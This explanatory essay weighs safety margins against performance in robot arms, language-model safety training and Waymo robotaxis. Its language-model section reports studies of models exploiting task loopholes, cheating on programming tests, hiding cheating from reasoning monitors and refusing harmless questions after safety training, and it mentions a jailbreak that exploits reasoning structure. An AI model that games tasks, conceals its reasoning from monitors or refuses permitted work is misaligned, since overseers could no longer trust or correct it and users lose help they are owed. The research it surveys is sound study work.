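Bajrami and colleagues considered only zones large enough for the robot to stop in time if a person approached at 1.6 m/s, then used the recordings to choose the most productive one. This avoided most of the danger of fitting a zone to past behaviour, since accidents often happen when someone does something new. If an operator walks in from a side that nobody has used before, the robot still has time to stop. If traffic changes, efficiency falls before safety does. A safety engineer also reviewed each proposal, and the camera never controlled the robot.

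The danger is greater when engineers use past behaviour to change the formula's assumptions. Suppose recordings show that nobody has approached faster than 0.8 m/s, so the engineers replace the assumed speed of 1.6 m/s with 0.8 m/s. The slow system's margin falls from 2.09 m to 1.53 m without any new equipment, but someone who walks in at normal speed could reach the arm while it is still moving.

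*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a human speed of 0.8 m/s in an example because the workspace is small. That might be reasonable if a table keeps people from walking in, but reaching is faster than walking, and the standard for positioning safety equipment assumes 2 m/s for a reaching arm.

A faster sensing system, by contrast, protects better against surprises even with a smaller zone. If someone runs in at 3 m/s, the formula requires 3.07 m with the slow system and 1.72 m with the fast one. Both zones are too small, but the slow system's falls short by 0.98 m and the fast system's by 0.56 m. Shrinking the margin because the robot reacts sooner is therefore safer than shrinking it because people have behaved predictably so far.

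### Letting an unproven controller run under supervision

The scheduling and zoning experiments both kept the learned software away from the function that protects people. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general way to do this, called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but has not been proved safe, with a simple controller that has. A monitor switches from the complex controller to the simple one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes the result as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

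*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast program, which may contain mistakes, sorts the list first. A small, proven checker then checks that the result is in order and that the fast program hasn't lost or changed any item. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

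A robot's monitor allows a command only if, even in the worst case, the robot will still be in its recoverable region at the next check. This region is the set of states, such as positions and speeds, from which the simple controller can keep the robot within its safety limits. The monitor tests for recoverability because the best movement is hard to define, so it usually cannot check whether a command is the right one.

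Suppose the arm from the earlier example is moving at its maximum speed of 1.0 m/s towards a line it must not cross. The simple controller brakes and stops the arm in 0.15 m. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the arm can travel 0.10 m between checks. The complex controller can therefore run until the arm is 0.25 m from the line.

Now suppose the engineers are unsure of the brakes and assume a stopping distance of 0.30 m, and their monitor checks only every 0.4 seconds. The monitor must take over when the arm is still 0.70 m from the line. If the brakes worked as well as before and the checks were more frequent, the arm could safely go 0.45 m further. Instead, it has to work in a smaller space or move more slowly near the edge.

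An over-cautious monitor can cancel most of the benefit of a better controller. If a job takes 10 seconds with the complex controller and 20 with the simple one, switching to the simple one in 5% of jobs gives an average of 10.5 seconds. Switching in 60% gives 16 seconds, so the factory loses six of the ten seconds it hoped to save. Better sensors and more accurate models of the machine allow the monitor to wait longer before switching without reducing safety.

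The simple controller also limits what the complex one may do. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the controller of the older 747. According to Sha, the aircraft should fly only in conditions that the secondary controller can handle. A more capable simple controller would enlarge the recoverable region, but it might be harder to prove safe.

Simplex reduces the assurance burden that Krueger emphasises, because engineers can replace the complex controller without proving the new one safe. They must still prove that the monitor and simple controller work, act in time and cannot be corrupted by faults in the complex software. The sensors must also be reliable, since the monitor cannot protect a person they miss. The fallback must be safe in its setting too. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air,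 and a whole fleet of vehicles stopping at once can cause new problems.

### Settling the question for a new machine

Engineers could start by measuring how long a new machine takes to stop at its highest speed with its heaviest load. They could then calculate the protective distance twice, once with the real sensors and once with no sensor delay or measurement error. The difference is the most that better sensing could shorten this distance. If it is only a few centimetres, the engineers should look at the brakes, the weight of the arm or its speed instead.

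They would then need to compare the improved system with the old one at the same level of output. The tests should include human-sized dummies that approach quickly, change direction or appear from behind an obstacle, since ordinary shifts may contain few such events. If the new system keeps at least as much distance in these tests and finishes more work, the old margin was partly due to the old system's lack of information. If it finishes more work only by letting the dummies come closer, the factory has traded safety for speed.

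Humanoid robots show why the measurements have to come first. A two-legged robot may fall if it stops abruptly mid-stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that the robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and the phase of its step. Engineers can only use the longest time they have measured, and a later stop might take longer. The robot may also walk towards the person, so its speed adds to theirs.

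The stopping distance allowed for a walking robot is partly due to uncertainty about how quickly it can stop at each phase of its step. Engineers could measure how much is due to this uncertainty by stopping the robot many times at each phase. If the stopping times are consistent within each phase, the software could use a shorter margin during the phases from which the robot stops quickly. If they still vary widely, the robot needs the long margin all the time until engineers build one that balances better.

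## Whether safety training costs language models capability

Researchers measure how safety training affects a language model's capability by testing the model before and after training and comparing the scores. Nobody can yet analyse the effect as engineers can for a robot arm, where they can calculate how much of the safety margin comes from slow or imprecise sensing and how much from braking. Some language models have lost most of their mathematical skill after safety training and others have lost almost none, depending largely on the training method. The result also depends on what counts as safety, because some safe behaviour, such as recognising a medical emergency, is itself a skill.

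### What the alignment tax measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples or with rewards, to shape how it answers and which requests it refuses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

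tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after

The benchmark is a set of tests of general ability. If a model's score falls from 70% to 65%, its tax is 5 points, and if the score instead rises to 72%, the tax is −2 points.

The formula omits the time and money spent on training, although the term usually includes them. It also omits the continuing cost of checking the model, which Krueger emphasises. It covers only the tasks in the benchmark, so a model that wrongly refuses a customer's harmless question may still get full marks in mathematics. The formula also doesn't measure how much safety the developer gained, so it isn't enough to judge whether a tax of 5 points was worthwhile.

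### Early losses and gains

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning, rewarding the kinds of reply that people preferred. People liked its answers better than the original model's, but it did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost performance.

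In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that this training reduced the ability of small models, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better after it on tests that gave them no worked examples. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) again found losses of ability. The best compromise they tested was to average the model's parameters from before and after training.

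All three teams trained models to be helpful as well as harmless, so their results do not isolate the effect of safety.

### The angle between safety and capability

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why the tax varies. A language model represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model behave more safely, and that moving it in other directions improves abilities such as arithmetic. If the safety direction is at right angles to all the ability directions, training can improve safety without affecting those abilities.

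The tax rate is

τ = ‖P_C v*‖²

Here v* is the safety direction, with length 1, and P_C v* is its projection onto the capability subspace, which contains all the directions that affect capabilities. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, the rate is cos² α, which is 0 at 90 degrees and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

Training can move the point only a limited distance before the model changes too much. If that distance is 1, the largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is √(1 − τ).

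| Angle | Tax rate | Change in capability if all movement is towards safety | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |

The name "tax rate" is misleading, because squaring the cosine of the angle removes its sign. Safety training improves capability at 60 degrees and reduces it by the same amount at 120 degrees, yet the rate is 0.25 in both cases. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case where any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but the rate is also 1 at an angle of zero, where Young's equation has the two rising together. The rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but a developer would also need the sign to know whether safety training improves or reduces capability.

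Young also predicts which overlaps between safety and capability will persist in larger models. Some directions overlap only because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. On average, this adds about m/d to the tax rate, where m is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and d is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the addition is about 0.01, and doubling the dimensions halves it. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves. Knowledge of chemistry also helps people make dangerous compounds, so Young expects the overlap for chemistry to remain in larger models and the overlap for arithmetic to shrink.

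This would help settle whether a particular loss reflects a real limit, but it is still only theory. It assumes that safety is a single known direction and that training makes only small changes, and it describes average behaviour rather than behaviour under attack. Young notes that earlier experiments fit the theory but would fit many other theories equally well.

### Reasoning lost and recovered

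The largest recent capability losses occur in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe replies to 38.3% of harmful requests.

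The researchers suspected that s1.1-7B lost ability because other models had written its training examples, and training on them pulled it away from its own way of reasoning. So they had it rewrite each example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and retrained the model from the start.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe replies, original | Safe replies, rewritten |
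|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the score on one mathematics test from 81.4% to 10.2%. Rewriting the examples recovered about three-quarters of the loss in average reasoning performance for that dataset, so most of that loss was avoidable. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1.

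A further experiment supports the explanation. When Xie and colleagues raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, keeping the total at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But they also report 16.4% accuracy for what appears to be the same case with no rewritten examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In one version, safety training caused no measurable loss of reasoning ability. When only a small set of added parameters was trained on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model averaged 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% of its replies were safe. Both figures are higher than before safety training, although the gain in reasoning is small enough to be due to chance. Training the same way on the original examples left all three safety scores unchanged. That training seems to have had little effect, so the comparison does not show how much the rewriting contributed.

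The choice of baseline also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 40.2% on reasoning and 82.8% on safe replies. The fully trained model with rewritten DirectRefusal examples beat it on both but was much worse on general knowledge, scoring 20.1% against Qwen's 57.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions across 14 subjects.

Safety training also made s1.1-7B answer fewer harmless questions, an effect the reasoning tests did not measure. Before safety training, the model answered every question in a set of harmless questions designed to look dangerous. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered about half of them. After training with R1-ACT, which teaches a model to judge whether a request is harmful before responding, it answered 81.2%.

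### Training at right angles to other abilities

Several teams have tried to prevent this loss of capability by restricting how safety training can change a model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming through a model and recorded the inputs to its layers. They then allowed only changes that would keep the layers' outputs for those inputs the same.

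Suppose one part of a network multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 3, then adds the results. If general tasks use only the first input, developers can change the 3 without affecting those tasks. For a harmful request where both inputs are 1, changing the 3 to 1 lowers the output from 5 to 3.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reduced harmful replies from 13.8% to 0.5% on one safety test and from 41.9% to 19.5% on another, while no score on seven tests of general ability fell by more than 0.1 points. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the largest loss was 2.9 points, on a test of following instructions. None of the tests in this comparison was designed to detect needless refusals.

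Real networks rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues also allowed changes in directions that general tasks used very little. When they increased the number of recorded general examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe, because fewer directions remained free. Restricting changes to these directions made the trade-off between safety and general ability much smaller but did not remove it.

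Sun and colleagues used a related method. They worked out which changes would affect performance on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples, and removed that part from each safety update. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after two stages of safety training:

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | Restricted safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 44.8% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
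| Following instructions | 64.3% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Short factual questions | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Resisting misleading wording | 77.6% | 66.9% | 72.4% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 73.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% |

The method recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions, but academic knowledge fell further than it did with ordinary training. The method protects the abilities that developers sample, but others may still decline.

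The restricted version of training also took longer. A single stage took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training. Mixing in general examples, the older remedy, took more than 4 hours. The restriction therefore replaced some of the loss in the model's scores with extra training time, which the formula for the tax does not count.

### Protecting safety while teaching a new task

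Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its safety even when the new training examples are harmless. SafeLoRA is designed to prevent this by comparing the model's parameters before and after its original safety training and keeping new changes in line with that difference.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compared SafeLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on four small models. They measured accuracy on the new task and the share of replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts that were classified as harmful by an automatic judge. The table shows results for the most accurate version of the model under each method.

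| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 4B, science | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 8B, school mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
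| Llama 8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |

In the first three rows, SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy. Qwen 8B gained on both measures in mathematics but lost on both in science, so the method's effect on accuracy varies even for the same model. Limiting the changes may sometimes stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely, which would explain the gains in accuracy, but this experiment did not test that.

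The baseline is a model fine-tuned without protection, which may already be less safe than the original. These results therefore show whether developers can preserve safety during fine-tuning without losing much capability, rather than whether the original safety training reduced capability.

### Teaching good conduct more broadly

Most of these experiments taught models to refuse harmful requests. Two others tried to shape behaviour more generally.

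In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between two actions, this model picked the harmful or deceptive one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions from sources the documents had not drawn on, the rates were 6% and 40%.

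The difference persisted after both models went through the same further training, but adding the documents slightly lowered the average score on seven capability tests, from 0.49 to 0.45. Adding them only near the end of pretraining reduced the drop to 0.02. Tice and colleagues did only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

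In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other fields. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

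Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the training did not impair the model's ability to follow instructions and that the model's health answers became more accurate. The 53 tests were not designed to detect a loss in mathematics or ordinary programming, so they cannot establish that the training left all of the model's capabilities intact.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

People who expect safety training to make models more capable argue that a model must understand what people need before it can act safely, and that the same understanding makes it more useful. One of OpenAI's examples fits this argument because the safer answer is also the better one. A user says they are stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, this week and asks only for calming films. The comparison model suggests some films. The model trained on beneficial traits warns that stopping suddenly can cause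 seizures, advises the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose gradually, and then suggests films.

Critics reply that such examples count helpfulness as safety. Good medical advice raises both the safety score, because it prevents harm, and the performance score, because giving advice is the model's job, so one improvement is counted twice. Kroll and colleagues criticize researchers for this kind of confusion between safety and improved functionality. The overlap disappears when a user asks for help with something dangerous, because a refusal may protect other people but the user gets no help.

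OpenAI's researchers partly answered this objection by showing that training for helpfulness alone did not produce the safer behaviour. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten tests of alignment and health, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

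Safe behaviour seems to depend on more than skill. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to raise their model's rate of safe replies from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is dangerous, so it must already have been able to recognise most of the harmful requests and learned to respond to them differently.

More skill can even make a model's behaviour worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a comparison between two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model with extra reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in its tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the comparison covers only one family of models and one test.

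Capability seems necessary for some kinds of safe behaviour, but it does not guarantee any of them. It is most plausible that safety training improves capability where the danger comes from poor answers, as in medical advice, and least plausible where the danger is that someone will use a good answer to cause harm.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If safety tests partly measure skill, developers can raise their safety scores simply by building more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined this across many models. It combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it.

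Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capability, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and another of moral judgement. Scores on others, such as tests of whether a model flatters its user, did not. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models were less safe. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety, and recommended developing safety benchmarks on which scores do not simply rise with capability.

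A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still measure something important. If larger models make fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients are safer, whatever the cause. But such a result is not evidence that a developer's safety work achieved anything, and comparing the benchmark with a capability score will almost automatically make safety and performance appear to coincide.

Scores on newer alignment tests may depend less on general capability. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on a large set of these tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation. If general capability determined most of the scores, the tests should have correlated much more strongly. However, the researchers did not report this as a test of Ren's finding, and a weak correlation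 can also mean that some of the tests are noisy.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite confusion, in which lost capability looks like lost safety. After they fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, some models also answered dangerous requests with single letters. The automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies harmful. One model's rate of harmful replies was 48.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.8% with SafeLoRA, but much of that drop may have come from the model writing coherent sentences again.

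The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion. A Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting safety and capability separately rather than as one combined score. For defences against misuse, they also recommend reporting needless refusals, added delay and added computation, which would cover much of what the simple formula misses.

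### Hacking skill and guessing

Two hypothetical cases show how differently safety and capability can be related. In the first, a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%.

The lost capability is the safety gain here, because the developer removed the material to make the model worse at hacking. A security firm that wanted to test its own defences would still regard the 10-point drop as a tax. Young would expect a lasting link for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The protection is also modest. The model fails twice as often as it would have with the material, but it still succeeds at four hacking tasks in five.

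The second case concerns guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and any guess at the other 40 is wrong. One model guesses at 24 of those 40, while the other guesses at two and admits that it does not know the rest.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, but on the rest the first gives wrong answers and the second says it does not know. A capability benchmark based on accuracy would rank them equally, but the second is much safer for someone who acts on its answers. Its developer need not have removed any of the model's knowledge to make it safer. In practice, the user would lose some lucky guesses, and a model that is too ready to say it does not know would also withhold correct answers.

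### Reasoning that people can read

Google DeepMind cites written reasoning as an example of a technique that helps both performance and oversight. A model that writes out its steps can solve harder problems, and people or monitoring software can read those steps and stop a bad plan before the model acts on it.

Visible reasoning has a well-established benefit to performance, but its benefit to oversight now depends on how developers train the model. Ulurmak and Kurban cite research by Baker and colleagues on how monitoring deteriorates when training gives models an incentive to hide signs of cheating in their reasoning. They also cite evidence that strong cues in a prompt can change the displayed reasoning, so the text is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. Showing the reasoning can also create a new weakness. In one study, attackers used the structure of the reasoning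 to get several commercial models to answer requests they would normally refuse.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more honest. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on beneficial health conversations scored 0.663 for avoiding deception in its reasoning, while the comparison model scored 0.595.

The example therefore still holds when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem and developers do not reward it for making those steps look harmless. Penalising every extra step to save computing could weaken the example by training the model to write less, which leaves a monitor with less to check.

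## Driverless taxis and the traffic around them

Driverless taxis are a good test of whether a machine's safety gains persist in everyday use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven hundreds of millions of miles on public streets with nobody at the wheel, and its cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers do. It is less clear whether cities benefit overall, because the cars also affect traffic flow and the total amount of driving.

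### An independent test of the crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

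Crashes involving driverless cars and human drivers were hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial contact to the US road safety regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 company reports, leaving 977 incidents, then excluded those that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

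| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate. The overall result is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of a 60% to 75% reduction.

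Waymo cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Some of that reduction comes from empty cars, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars involved had nobody inside. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and proving a low death rate takes far more driving.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in only two crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. The study could not show a benefit for cyclists, because there were only three crashes involving them, about as many as human drivers would have had. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average doesn't by itself make a driverless car safe.

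Their findings apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. In IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that companies redact some crash descriptions completely, and that the records do not distinguish a person steering a car remotely from a person advising it. They want companies to report miles every month for each location. A 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the reports, but reading each description by hand will still become impractical as fleets grow.

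### The company's own figures

Waymo published a larger comparison in September 2026, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. Waymo also reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, a reduction the IIHS study was too small to detect.

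The two estimates for injury crashes, 81% and 82%, rest on very different human baselines. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo assumes people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises its baseline by about half. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crowded districts have more crashes, so the IIHS method may understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

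Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data for others to check. The gain per mile is hard to dismiss because IIHS researchers also found a large reduction, using a different method and a baseline less favourable to Waymo. But crash counts omit some harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services.

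### Waiting times, prices and empty miles

Researchers have measured Waymo's safety much better than its efficiency. Passengers care about the wait, the journey time and the fare, while other road users care about congestion. Public evidence on these outcomes is patchy, and much of it is indirect.

The price-comparison company Obi collected waiting times in the San Francisco area in late 2025. Waymo's average wait was 5.74 minutes, compared with 5.14 for Lyft and 3.15 for Uber, according to TechCrunch. Waymo's average had been 4.28 minutes in April. Tesla, which still had a person in each car, averaged 15.32 minutes. Tesla had about 156 cars and Waymo about 1,000, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), so fleet size may explain much of the difference between the two companies' waits.

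Fares do not show how efficient the services are either. Obi (2026) found that Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre, less than half as much as Waymo, Uber or Lyft. But Tesla was paying its safety drivers, and a company trying to win customers can charge less than a ride costs to provide. Obi compared waits and prices but not how long each service takes to drive the same route, which cautious driving would affect more directly.

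The best efficiency data concern empty driving. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed nearly 14 million Waymo trips in California from August 2023 to December 2025. Passengers were aboard for about 54% of the 86 million miles driven. Earlier research put the empty share for conventional ride-hailing at more than 40%, so it is not clearly better. Waymo's occupied share rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then stopped improving.

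A company can shorten waits by running a bigger fleet and keeping more empty cars near likely customers, but those cars add to traffic as they drive around. Abdelhalim told the reporter Emily Smith (*Why, Robot*, 2026) that Waymo has to send cars out from depots, while human drivers start from homes spread around the city.

More recent figures are worse. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Waymo's cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with a passenger. The increase in empty miles may be temporary, because Waymo was preparing to expand and had just resumed using freeways after a pause of more than two months.

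Reported collisions fell from 291 to 201 over the same two quarters, so Waymo became safer per mile and per ride while driving more per ride. These figures don't measure how much the extra cars slowed other traffic.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo reported in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

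Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told city supervisors that the cars had handled the early stages of the outage without much trouble, The Voice of San Francisco reports. By evening the cars were encountering more dark junctions, and they were sending more requests than the remote workers could answer promptly.

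Cars waiting for an answer stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood described fire engines and buses stuck behind them (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cites three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended its service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to depots in groups.

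Yet Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* notes that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The driving software mostly worked. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In response, it updated the software so that cars receive information about power cuts and can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo gave no figures for the update's effect on delays or crashes.

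Fewer checks would mean more danger if remote staff often stopped cars from making mistakes. But if staff approved nearly every crossing the software had planned, the checks mostly wasted time, and Waymo could remove them at little risk. Waymo could show which was the case by publishing how often staff overruled the software at dark signals.

### How a cheap check becomes expensive

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet normally sends 5 requests a minute, for unrelated reasons, and remote staff can clear 10 a minute. Hardly any car has to wait. Then the traffic lights fail and 30 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by the difference:

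waiting requests = (30 − 10) × minutes since the lights failed

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. Staff need an hour to clear them, so a car that joins the queue then will wait an hour, even if the power returns and no further requests arrive.

Each request still takes 6 seconds of staff time. On an ordinary day, that delays almost nobody. During the blackout, one extra request at the start delays each of the 900 requests that arrive in the next half hour by 6 seconds, adding 90 minutes of waiting in total. A designer who considers only one car keeps the check because it takes seconds and might prevent a crash.

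Doubling the staff would still leave 300 requests waiting after half an hour. Tripling it would stop the queue growing, but on ordinary days the workers would be idle five-sixths of the time. The existing staff could keep up if software let cars handle four out of five dark junctions alone. Dark junctions account for 25 of the 30 requests a minute, so the software would reduce the total to 10 a minute, made up of 5 from dark junctions and the usual 5.

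The example is simpler than a real blackout. A stopped car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly. But the car may also block cars behind it, which then need help too.

Remote support saves money because many cars share a few workers. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated how many workers a support centre needs when requests arrive in large batches, and concluded that such centres are much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. In their model, a batch arises when one car consults many people at once, though they note that disasters also produce batches. Demand on Waymo's staff is light in normal conditions. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, an average of little more than one a minute. That average is a poor guide to how many workers a blackout would require.

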